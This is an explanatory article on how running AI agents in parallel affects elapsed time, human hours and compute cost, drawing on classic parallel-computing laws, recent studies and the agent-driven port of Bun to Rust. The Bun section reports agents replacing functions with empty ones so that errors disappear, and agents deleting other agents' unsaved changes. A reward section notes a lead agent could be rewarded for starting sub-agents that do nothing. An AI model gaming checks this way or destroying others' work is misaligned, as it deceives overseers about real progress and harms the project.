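# Wall-clock speed and total cognitive effort when AI agents work in parallel

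## Elapsed time, human hours and agent hours are different quantities

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task with many steps, such as writing software, running it and fixing what fails, with little or no human input along the way. A user can run many agents at once, each on a part of the same project. People still decide what the project is for, tell the agents what they want, and read and correct the results.

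Whether using AI agents in parallel saves time depends on whose time one counts. A firm may finish a month's work in a week, while the engineer in charge spends as many hours on it as before and the computing bill rises. Computer scientists studied part of this problem in the 1960s, when they asked how much faster a program could run on many processors. Their definitions and bounds apply fairly well to agents, but less well to the person in charge, who can't be duplicated as a processor can.

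### The five quantities

Task size, E, is the amount of work in a task, counted in units of equal size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions, each with an outcome that the person wants. For a program made of similar modules, the unit can be a module. E does not measure duration, because two tasks of the same size can take very different amounts of time depending on who does them.

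Wall-clock time, T, is the time from the start of a task to its finish, including any waiting, regardless of who is working. Human effort, H, is the total hours of attention that people spend on the task. Liang counts the time spent specifying what the agent should do, verifying the output, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces that suit an agent. If an agent runs unattended for an hour, that adds one hour to T and nothing to H. A one-hour meeting of five people adds one hour to T and five to H if all other work on the task stops for it.

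Agent work, W, is the total running time of all the agents, so ten agents running in parallel for an hour add ten hours to W and one hour to T. The bill rises roughly with W. The relationship is inexact because providers usually charge by the token (the fragment of a word in which language models read and write text), and some models write faster than others.

Some steps cannot start until others have finished, so the work can be drawn as a graph in which each step is a point with an arrow to every step that uses its output. S, the longest chain, is the largest total duration along any route from the first step to the last. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on assigning work to agents, uses the same construction under its usual name, the critical path. In that paper, elapsed time is the longest path through the steps and cost is the sum over all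 of them, so making a step off the longest path cheaper or faster lowers the cost without changing the finishing time. Equating T with the longest path assumes that an agent is free whenever a step is ready, but with fewer agents, some steps have to wait.

### What p workers can and cannot do

Two lower limits on T follow from the definitions. In one hour, p agents can do at most p hours of agent work, so T is at least W/p. The steps on the longest chain have to follow one another, so T is also at least S. Together:

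T ≥ max(W/p, S)

How near a schedule can come to this limit is a question that Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, answered in 1974. Suppose that with unlimited processors a computation takes S rounds, with some number of operations in each round and W operations in all. With only p processors, a round of w operations takes w/p rounds, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most (w + p − 1)/p. Adding this over the S rounds gives

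T ≤ S + (W − S)/p

which is never more than W/p + S. Since the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger, such a schedule takes at most twice the theoretical minimum.

The limits are tight for adding up 1,024 numbers, which takes 1,023 additions. If the processors add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, the longest chain is 10 additions. With 16 processors, the lower limit is 1,023/16, or about 64 rounds, and Brent's upper limit is about 73. Adding the pairs level by level takes 67 rounds.

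Brent assumed that every operation takes the same time, that any processor can do any operation, and that communication takes no time. The bound W/p + S still holds when operations take different times, provided no worker stands idle while a step is ready. At any moment, either all p workers are busy, which can last at most W/p in total, or the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can last at most S. Communication is a bigger problem. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *SquidAgent* that existing systems of parallel agents often run slower than a single agent. They attribute this to the effort agents spend rebuilding context that the coordinating agent already had and reconciling outputs that do not fit together. W then rises with p instead of being fixed by the task, and the reconciling can also lengthen S.

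### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known limit on parallel work comes from Amdahl (1967), which predates Brent's result. Amdahl, then at IBM, was arguing for faster single processors over machines with many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs managed data, and that this "housekeeping" appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel machines could reach at most five to seven times the speed of sequential ones.

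His paper contains no equations, but the formula that bears his name takes two lines to derive. Let one worker need one unit of time for the whole task. A share s of that time is serial, meaning that no second worker can help with it, and the remaining 1 − s divides evenly among p workers. The task then takes s + (1 − s)/p, and the speedup, the old time over the new, is

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/p)

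As p grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a serial share of 20 per cent, where four processors give a speedup of 2.5 and no number of processors gives more than 5. That limit of 5 is also the lower end of Amdahl's range, which is consistent with halving his 40 per cent figure to 20.

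The time in this derivation has the same form as Brent's upper limit, with W = 1 and S = s. Brent's limit is the longest a well-scheduled computation can take, whereas Amdahl's formula gives the exact time because his serial and parallel parts never overlap. A task may finish sooner than Amdahl's formula predicts if serial work on one piece can overlap with work on others, as when a person checks one module while agents write others.

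Agents working on tasks of fixed size roughly follow Amdahl's law. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, assigned in advance, and varied how many subtasks depended on one another. For five agents, the law sets a maximum speedup of 3.6 when 90 per cent of the work is parallel, 1.7 at 50 per cent and 1.2 at 20 per cent. The measured speedups followed the same order. In the most parallel condition, the typical speedup was 2.2. This was below the maximum overall, although teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested, did not fall significantly short of it. On the most serial tasks, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but did far more agent work, using 5.83 times as many tokens.

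Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to the assumption that the task stays the same size. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The Sandia group reported 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson's explanation was that scientists with a bigger machine do not run the old problem faster. They refine the grid or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and its other serial parts take about as long as before, while the parallel part grows with the machine. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)p to do the same work, so

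scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)p

which rises in a straight line with p and has no ceiling.

*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that spends 28 seconds preparing a project and then about 25 seconds scoring each paper, five papers at a time. Parallel scoring saves no time on one paper, but the estimated speedup is 2.9 for five papers and reaches 4.3 with more, close to the maximum of five for five workers. The speedup grows with the same number of workers because the 28 seconds of preparation become a smaller part of the task. These estimates leave out queues and the provider's rate limits.

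Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, called the two laws identical, and a substitution confirms this. Amdahl's s is a share of the time on one processor and Gustafson's s′ is a share of the time on p processors, so s = s′/(s′ + (1 − s′)p). Substituting this into Amdahl's formula gives Gustafson's. The open question is whether people with more workers do the same task sooner or a larger task in the same time. Choosing the larger task may yield less than it seems to. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 technical report, notes that in many scientific algorithms the work grows faster than the size of the problem, so twice the processors, kept busy for the same time, handle a problem less than twice as large.

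### Linear growth and square-root growth

People may respond to cheap agents as Gustafson's colleagues responded to cheap processors, by taking on larger projects. If so, how the required hours grow with project size matters more than how many hours today's project needs.

If hours grow linearly with task size, a task 100 times as large takes 100 times the hours. If they grow as the square root of task size, that task takes only 10 times the hours, and doubling a task adds about 41 per cent. Square-root growth is one kind of sublinear growth, in which doubling the task less than doubles the hours.

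The usual shorthand is O(E) for linear growth and O(√E) for square-root growth. Strictly, "H is O(E)" means that, for some constant c, H is at most c × E once E is large enough, so the notation gives an upper limit on growth. Liang, like many authors, uses it more loosely for growth in proportion to E. Both uses leave out the constant, which can matter a great deal. For example, an agent that cuts the human effort per decision from 1 to 0.1 cuts the human hours for every project to a tenth, but human effort is still O(E), and a project of twice the size still takes twice the hours.

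Elapsed time (T) and human hours (H) can grow at different rates. In Liang's model, where people each direct agents and must coordinate with one another, the shortest possible T grows as √E while H grows as E. It is therefore useful to distinguish effort scaling from organisational scaling. Effort scaling is how H grows with E. In Liang's account, this depends heavily on the novelty fraction, which is the share of decisions that an agent cannot infer and a person must supply. Organisational scaling is how T and H change as more people, each with agents, share a task.

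### A program of 100 modules

Suppose one person wants a program of 100 modules, and no module needs the output of another. The person first plans the whole program. For each module, the person writes a specification, an agent writes the code, and the person checks and corrects it. At the end, an agent joins the modules.

| Step | Who does it | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the program | Person | 1 hour, once | 1 hour |
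| Specify a module | Person | 1 minute each | 100 minutes |
| Write a module | Agent | 60 minutes each | 100 hours |
| Check a module | Person | 4 minutes each | 400 minutes |
| Correct a module | Person | 1 minute each | 100 minutes |
| Join the modules | Agent | 1 hour, once | 1 hour |

With the module as the unit, E is 100. The person spends 6 minutes on each module, 10 hours in all, and 1 hour on the plan, so H = 11 hours. The agents spend 100 hours on the modules and 1 hour joining them, so W = 101 hours. If the person and a single agent take the modules one at a time and their work never overlaps, T = H + W = 112 hours.

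The longest chain is far shorter, at 186 minutes, so S = 3.1 hours. It consists of the plan (60 minutes), any one module from specification to correction (66 minutes) and the joining (60 minutes). The other 99 modules don't lengthen the chain because no module has to wait for another.

The gap between 112 hours and 3.1 hours is wide, and Brent's upper limit does not determine how far T can fall if the same person starts more agents. The limit assumes that any worker can do any step, but here the agents cannot do the person's share, and one person can keep only a limited number of agents busy. Another open question is how H changes if the program doubles to 200 modules.

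## How parallel agents shorten a task, and what they cost

In the program of 100 modules, the agents worked for a total of 101 hours however many of them shared the job. In practice, total effort W grows with the number of agents because sharing background and reconciling outputs take extra work, and beyond some number of agents the wall-clock time T can start to rise again. This extra work arises even if nobody supervises the agents.

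### How agents share a task

Most systems have a lead agent, or orchestrator, that divides the task and starts a sub-agent for each part. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the lead agent decides during the run which sub-agents to create, and gives each one a role, a model, a set of tools and a context (the text the model can read). Separate contexts let sub-agents work without waiting for one another, but each context leaves out what the other sub-agents have decided, so two may write the same function or use different names for the same data. The lead agent then merges the outputs, and some agent has to fix any parts that don't work together.

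Only the sub-agents' stage gets shorter as more agents join:

T = splitting + slowest sub-agent + merging + repair

W = splitting + all sub-agents added together + merging + repair

Adding agents can eventually add more time than it saves. As an invented example, suppose that each agent spends half an hour reading the plan before starting its equal share of the 100 hours of module writing, and that one agent then merges the results, spending 15 minutes on each share. With p agents, where p is at least 2, the wall-clock time in hours is T = 0.5 + 100/p + 0.25p, and the total work in agent-hours is W = 100 + 0.75p.

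| Agents | T (hours) | W (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| 5 | 21.75 | 103.75 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 115 |
| 50 | 15 | 137.5 |
| 100 | 26.5 | 175 |

A hundred agents take longer than five and do 69 per cent more work. T is lowest when one more agent would add as much merging time as it saves in writing time. If the writing takes W₁ hours and merging takes m hours per agent, the best number of agents is p = √(W₁/m), here 20, and the shortest time is 2√(mW₁) plus the reading time. With four times as much writing, the best number would be 40, and the task would take about twice as long (20.5 hours). Merging in pairs would help if the merges did not depend on one another. Formulas like this are rough guides at best. Lin and colleagues propose an Amdahl-style rule for agent speedup and describe it as a back-of-envelope model, not a validated law.

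### Slow agents and repeated work

The table assumes that all the sub-agents finish together. Suppose instead that their running times average one hour but follow an exponential distribution, with many short runs and a few long ones. With ten agents running, the first finishes after a tenth of an hour on average, the next after another ninth of an hour, and so on, so the last finishes after an average of 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1 = 2.9 hours. Ten hours of work then take 2.9 hours, a speedup of 3.4 from ten agents. Cutting the task into more pieces than there are agents reduces the waiting, because agents that finish early can take another piece, but it also leaves more pieces to explain and merge.

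Gao and colleagues tried ten models as lead agents on 400 tasks of eight types. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time. They conclude that the time saved by parallelism depends on waiting and repeated work. They measured the saving by dividing the time a run would have taken in series by the time it actually took. This doesn't account for any work that the splitting itself created, so the saving over a single agent may be smaller.

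A language model scored how well the lead agents divided, delegated and merged the work, and merging scored lowest. The test may make lead agents look worse than they would be in practice, because under its rules they couldn't see the whole task or do any of the work themselves.

### Dividing a task and repeating it

Agents can also each attempt the whole task, after which a test or a judge picks the best result. If each agent succeeds at its part or attempt with probability q, a task divided into p parts that must all be right succeeds with probability qᵖ. The probability of at least one success in p attempts at the whole task is 1 − (1 − q)ᵖ. Ten parts at 90 per cent each all succeed only 35 per cent of the time, whereas ten attempts at 30 per cent each include a success 97 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that agents fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model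 because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Having several agents attempt the same task at once saves time by removing the wait for another try, although each attempt takes just as long. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, one agent that starts again after each failure needs 3.3 attempts on average. Ten agents working at once need an average of 1.03 rounds, so they finish 3.2 times as fast, but they make 10.3 attempts, which is about three times the agent work. The successful attempt must also be identified. Tests can do this for much code, but choosing the best of ten market analyses may take nearly as long as writing one.

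### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version, with 180 combinations on four sets, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* on Google's research blog. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so each agent in a group could use less computation than the single agent.

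| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Not applicable | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | Not at all; a final step joins the outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | With one another, in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | Through a lead agent | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | Through a lead agent and with one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

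The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On Finance Agent, a test of entry-level financial analysis, centralised groups succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and single agents 34.9 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One sub-agent could follow the news while another searched company filings. On PlanCraft, where agents make items in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the crafting agent could see both. The group then used up its budget on messages. On the other four sets, groups mostly did about the same as single agents or slightly worse. Across all tasks and groups, performance fell by an average of 0.3 per cent.

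The best-supported statistical result is that groups of agents add little once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models will exceed that rate on more tasks. Kim and Liu still expect better models to increase the need for groups, if the arrangement suits the task. Both the finding and the expectation can be right if people give better models harder tasks.

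Some of the other figures need care. Kim and Liu report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this number comes from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs. The independent groups failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents failed 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. The independent groups also don't test repeated attempts, because the final step joined their outputs without choosing among them. The token costs are uncertain too. Centralised groups had almost the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This is consistent with equal budgets only if the budgets left out some tokens, such as messages between agents.

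The study mainly measured success, but its turn counts allow a rough estimate of time. Three agents in a debate took 26.1 turns, or 8.7 each if they shared them equally, compared with 7.2 for one agent working alone. If all turns take equally long, the debate would finish no sooner than the single agent, even if all three agents were always busy. Three independent agents took 3.8 turns each and could finish in about half the single agent's time, but with more failures. Across the arrangements, total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the agents about tripled the turns. That curve is based on averages for groups of up to four agents, so it is weak evidence about groups of 50.

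### Time saved and tokens spent

A developer choosing the number of agents needs to know both the time and the tokens a task takes. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured both for the same task, but companies often report only one. Kim and colleagues report that agents use 15 times as many tokens, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system. That multiple means little without a baseline, since a chat reply uses far fewer tokens than a single agent working on the same research question.

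Moonshot's Kimi team reported in *Visual Agentic Intelligence* (2026) that K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents through up to 1,500 tool calls, such as searches or commands, and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. In a second post, the team gives the speedup as 4.5 times, without "up to", and recommends the swarm of sub-agents for work that can be done in parallel.

The speedup sets only wide limits on the total work. If 100 sub-agents worked throughout a task that finished 4.5 times faster, they would do about 22 times the work of a single agent. If splitting the task created no extra work, the total would stay the same, and only 4.5 agents would be busy on average. The real total is probably somewhere in between.

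Moonshot trained the lead agent to save time with a reward of this form:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards a real speedup over working in series, and the third rewards having sub-agents finish what they start. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, because otherwise the lead agent could earn reward by starting sub-agents that contribute nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sets out this formula and classes its source as a company report with too little detail for others to reproduce. In *SwarmBench*, K2.5 ran the most sub-agents but did not save the most time, which is a reason not to treat the 4.5 figure as typical.

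*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives token counts for different-sized groups of agents building applications. Total token use rose with group size, but tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. The total therefore grew more slowly than the group up to about that size, and faster beyond it. Smaller groups used fewer tokens overall, and groups of eight were not necessarily the fastest.

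### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of its bugs came from memory released too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used agents to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most of what outsiders know about the port comes from his account.

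Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one agent wrote or changed code, two or more others looked for faults, and an agent then applied the corrections. He began by discussing with the model, for about three hours, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and this discussion became a written guide. A workflow then worked out how long each field in Bun's data structures had to stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

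The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or deleted changes the others had not yet saved. Sumner banned those commands. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he spread the agents over four copies, 16 to each, for a peak of 64 agents. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

None of it worked at first. Sumner had also barred the agents from running the compiler while they wrote, because it was slow. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's change log by an individual, kiriz, found that the agents typically saved a change every nine seconds, while compiling takes minutes. About 16,000 errors therefore surfaced together, after agents had untangled circular dependencies in the code. Some agents "fixed" errors by replacing functions with empty ones, until Sumner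 tightened the reviewers' instructions.

*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors about 12 hours. Testing and cleaning up took most of the remaining time. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, they make about 1.4 million separate checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later every test passed on Linux. The agents also competed for one machine, which crashed several times, and a single slow search could block its disk for minutes. Even if the agents had written the code instantly, the project would have taken about nine days instead of 11.

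Sumner reports that the port succeeded, with 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all since fixed. Before the merge, the agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion new ones. They also read 72 billion tokens from a cache, which holds text the provider has already processed. Sumner puts the bill at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which may differ from what the computing cost Anthropic. He gives no total running time, but if at most 64 agents ran at once, W was no more than about 16,900 hours, the total for 64 agents working all 11 days.

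Sumner's own hours are less certain. Besides the three hours of preparation, he says he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading output and changing the loops when something went wrong, and compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself. Ten hours a day for 11 days would be 110 hours. kiriz counts 88 of the 6,778 changes as coming from Sumner's own computer and treats each as a human decision, but the log doesn't record how long each decision took.

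Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is 5,400 hours, about 20 times the 264 hours he could at most have spent before the merge. This comparison somewhat overstates how much human work the agents saved. The 264 hours leave out human work after the merge, including work on regressions and security findings. They also leave out the years people had put into the tests and the Zig code, which specified almost exactly what the agents had to build. And Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand, so using agents did not save it 5,400 hours.

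### Why the bill rises

The Bun port involved several of the reasons W usually rises as T falls. Many agents had to read the same guides, and others had to undo the damage when agents interfered with each other's work. The reviewers also added a great deal of work, but not all of it was due to the speedup, since a single agent working for months would have needed reviewers too.

Splitting a task among agents can also reduce the total text they read. A language model rereads its whole conversation at each turn, so the text an agent reads over k turns grows roughly as k². If p agents take k/p turns each, together they read about 1/p as much as one agent taking all k turns. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, which made up 92 per cent of what the Bun agents read, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens. The agents also have to read shared background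 and each other's messages, which can easily outweigh the saving.

A bill can grow because the team built more or because it paid more for the same work. Suppose the agents in the 100-module example worked 115 hours one month and 175 the next. The team may have built about 152 modules at the old cost per module. Or it may have built the same 100 modules with 100 agents instead of 20, which would have cost more and, according to the table, taken longer. The $165,000 bill for Bun was large because the task was large, as with the bigger simulations that Gustafson's colleagues ran on their bigger machine.

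A higher bill can also come from poor organisation. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, higher spending generally went with better results on mathematics and on downloading files, but not reliably on the other types of task. As lead agent, the small model Qwen3-30b-a3b often cost more and did worse than a much larger model from the same family. To tell these cases apart, a company has to record what its agents cost, how much they completed, and how well.

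## One person directing many agents

The formulas for splitting and merging don't account for people, but in the program of 100 modules, one person specifies, checks and corrects every module. Agents with finished modules wait their turn for that person, so adding agents shortens the job only while the person has time to spare.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep busy without making them wait. In the example, each module takes 60 minutes of an agent's time and 6 minutes of the person's attention. While one agent writes for 60 minutes, the person can attend to 60/6 = 10 others. With the first agent, that makes 11. In general,

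fan-out = 1 + agent time/attention time = (agent time + attention time)/attention time

The formula comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), in which Olsen and Goodrich wanted to measure fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run at once. They defined a robot's neglect tolerance as the time it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction time and neglect tolerance, and fan-out is one divided by that share. A car has almost no neglect tolerance, so its fan-out is about 1.

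Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) used a slightly different ratio, the time a robot is active after a command divided by the interaction time. If an agent is idle while the person attends to it, this gives 60/6 = 10 for the example instead of 11. The two figures are consistent because one of the 11 agents is always waiting on the person, so 10 are running.

Olsen and Wood tested their equation on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They couldn't observe how long an operator spent thinking about a robot, so they estimated interaction time indirectly. They gave each of eight people 18 robots and measured the average number moving at once (the fan-out) and how long each robot stayed active after a command. Dividing active time by fan-out gives an estimate of interaction time, which should be the same for all robots with the same controls. Average fan-out was 1.5, 2.9 and 5.1 for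 three types of robot, but estimated interaction time stayed between 2.8 and 3.1. When a smaller display forced people to scroll, the estimate rose by 25 to 46 per cent and fan-out fell.

A high fan-out does not mean more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect tolerance. Conversely, if the agents in the example took 6 minutes per module instead of 60, fan-out would fall from 11 to 2, but the person would still handle 10 modules an hour.

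### More agents for the same 100 modules

With 11 agents, the person plans for an hour, writes 11 specifications in 11 minutes, and then waits 50 minutes for the first module. From then on, the person spends 6 minutes on each agent in turn, checking and correcting its module and specifying its next one. A round of all 11 agents takes 66 minutes, just long enough for the first agent to finish its next module. The person approves the last module after 12 hours, and joining the modules takes another hour.

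T is therefore 13 hours, down from 112 hours with one agent. The person works for 11 of those hours and waits for about one, and an agent joins the modules in the last hour. The table shows the result for other numbers of agents, assuming that using more agents adds no merging work.

| Agents | T (hours) | H (hours) | Wait for the person in mid-project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 11 | None |
| 5 | 24.4 | 11 | None |
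| 11 | 13.0 | 11 | None |
| 12 | 12.9 | 11 | 6 minutes per module |
| 20 | 12.7 | 11 | 54 minutes per module |

The twelfth agent saves 6 minutes, all of it at the start and end of the job. In between, it only lengthens the queue, because the person now needs 72 minutes to visit every agent and each agent is ready again after 66. Adding more agents can't bring T below 12 hours, because the person has 11 hours of work to do before the joining can start.

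Amdahl's formula gives the same limit if the person's 11 hours and the hour of joining count as the serial part. For 11 agents, though, it gives 12 + 100/11, or about 21 hours, instead of 13, because it leaves out the overlap between the person's work and the agents'.

For a program of 200 modules, H is 21 hours. If joining still takes one hour, T can't fall below 22 hours, and with 11 agents it is about 23. Fan-out is still 11 because it depends on the times per module, not the number of modules, so the person can't make up for the larger program by starting more agents.

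All this assumes that agents finish at regular intervals. If the agents' times and the person's times instead follow exponential distributions with the same averages, the standard formula for several machines that share one repairer applies. With 11 agents, several modules are sometimes waiting at once, but the person is idle 16 per cent of the time, and the rate drops from 10 modules an hour to 8.4. A twelfth agent now raises the rate to 8.8, and 15 agents raise it to 9.6, though a finished module then waits 27 minutes on average. Waiting agents cost little because they produce no tokens, so it is reasonable to run somewhat more agents than the fan-out, provided the extra ones don't make the person's work harder.

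### The cost of switching

Extra agents probably make the person's work harder. Suppose that at each visit the person needs 3 minutes to recall what the module is for and what the agent was told. Attention per module rises from 6 minutes to 9, and fan-out falls to (60 + 9)/9 = 7.7, so the person can keep 7 agents busy. H rises from 11 hours to 16, and T is at least 17 hours.

The time a switch takes may grow with the number of agents. If each switch takes half a minute per running agent, fan-out is about 7, and the person completes about 6 modules an hour. With 20 agents, each module takes 16 minutes of attention, and the person completes fewer than 4 an hour. Human effort for the 100 modules rises from about 17 hours to about 28, on top of the money spent on the extra agents.

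Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because an operator with more robots has more to choose from and has to take in a new situation at every switch. They thought that taking in the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Olsen and Wood found some support for this when they varied the robots' speed. Slower robots need attention less often, so people ran more of them. As the average number of active robots of one type rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the estimated interaction time rose by 39 per cent. With the simplest robots, it fell as the number rose, perhaps because the fastest of them kept an operator fully occupied with one robot.

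Evidence on switching among today's programmers is less direct because it covers AI tools in general, not just agents running in parallel. *Evolving with AI*, a 2026 analysis of developers' activity logs, estimates that context switches rose by about 6.4 a month among developers who used AI and fell by about 7.6 a month among those who didn't. When asked, 53 per cent of developers said that AI had not changed how often they switched, and the rest were divided between those who said they switched more and those who said they switched less.

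A developer can reduce switching by reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, as the software engineer Addy Osmani recommends. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) compares the developer to a lock that only one thread of a program can hold at a time. If the 3 minutes in the example were needed only once for every four modules, H would be about 12 hours instead of 16. The saving would be smaller if each module needed its own recall, and agents that finished early would have to wait for review.

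### How many agents developers run

Developers who run agents in parallel usually run far fewer than 11. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research. Eight said they typically had three sessions open at once, and most had two to four. One had delegated small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), Osmani puts his own limit at three or four, and says it depends more on how hard each task is than on the number of agents.

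The developers had started running several agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one, but found that agents stopped to ask questions or got stuck, often without the developer noticing. Such interruptions reduce fan-out. If answering questions took 2 more minutes per module in the example, attention per module would rise to 8 minutes and fan-out would fall to 8.5. Similarly, Olsen and Wood found that tests of how long a robot could run alone overestimated how long operators left it alone, because operators stepped in when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to avoid it.

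Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a summary of each session and flags agents that need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. With the tool, they completed 0.445 tasks a minute instead of 0.272, a rise of 63 per cent, and their average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They also reported less effort tracking agents, but their sense of control did not increase significantly.

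The experiment therefore suggests that better tools can cut the time people spend keeping track of agents. Its results can't be used to estimate how many agents one person could supervise in ordinary work, because the developers did not have to review or merge any code. In the 100-module example, checking takes 4 of the 6 minutes of attention.

A person who read everything their agents wrote would have a very low fan-out. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a careful reader gets through 20 to 40. Reading an agent's output would then take 3.5 to 10 times as long as writing it, which gives a fan-out of 1.1 to 1.3. In practice the fan-out would be higher, because agents also spend time searching and running tests. But anyone who directs a dozen fast-writing agents must be relying on tests, samples or summaries for much of the checking.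 In the port of Bun, an existing test suite and other agents did most of the checking.

### METR's transcript study

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced the transcripts in January. A language model read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff member had spent gave a time-savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

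To estimate the time spent, the author added up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person had written to several agents in it. Someone who writes to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10 and leaves them running until noon is therefore counted as spending ten minutes, not half an hour or two hours. The measure thus estimates human effort, H, rather than wall-clock time, T. The estimate is rough because it counts a single short message as ten minutes and leaves out half an hour spent reading code without typing.

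The author regards each person's factor as a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain. People use agents for some work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building convenient but unnecessary tools. In a small sample from one staff member, this work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time without AI. Staff would also have worked faster in their own specialities than the generic engineer assumed in the estimate. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, though they were tested against only 34 human estimates. The transcripts also leave out work done without the agent. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half is 2.5 times as fast overall.

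People who ran more agents had higher factors. The staff member with the highest factor averaged at least 2.32 main agents, not counting the sub-agents these started, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That person often had more than ten sessions open, so the number of open sessions is a poor measure of how many agents are working. Similarly, when Olsen and Wood gave people 18 robots, they found far fewer moving.

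The author says the data cannot show whether running more agents caused the higher factors. The top user differed from the others in several ways. He used Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day, while no one else averaged more than 4.1, and he wrote detailed plans that sometimes let agents work alone for one to three hours or more. He may also have had tasks that suited agents better, which would have made it easier to save time and to run several agents at once.

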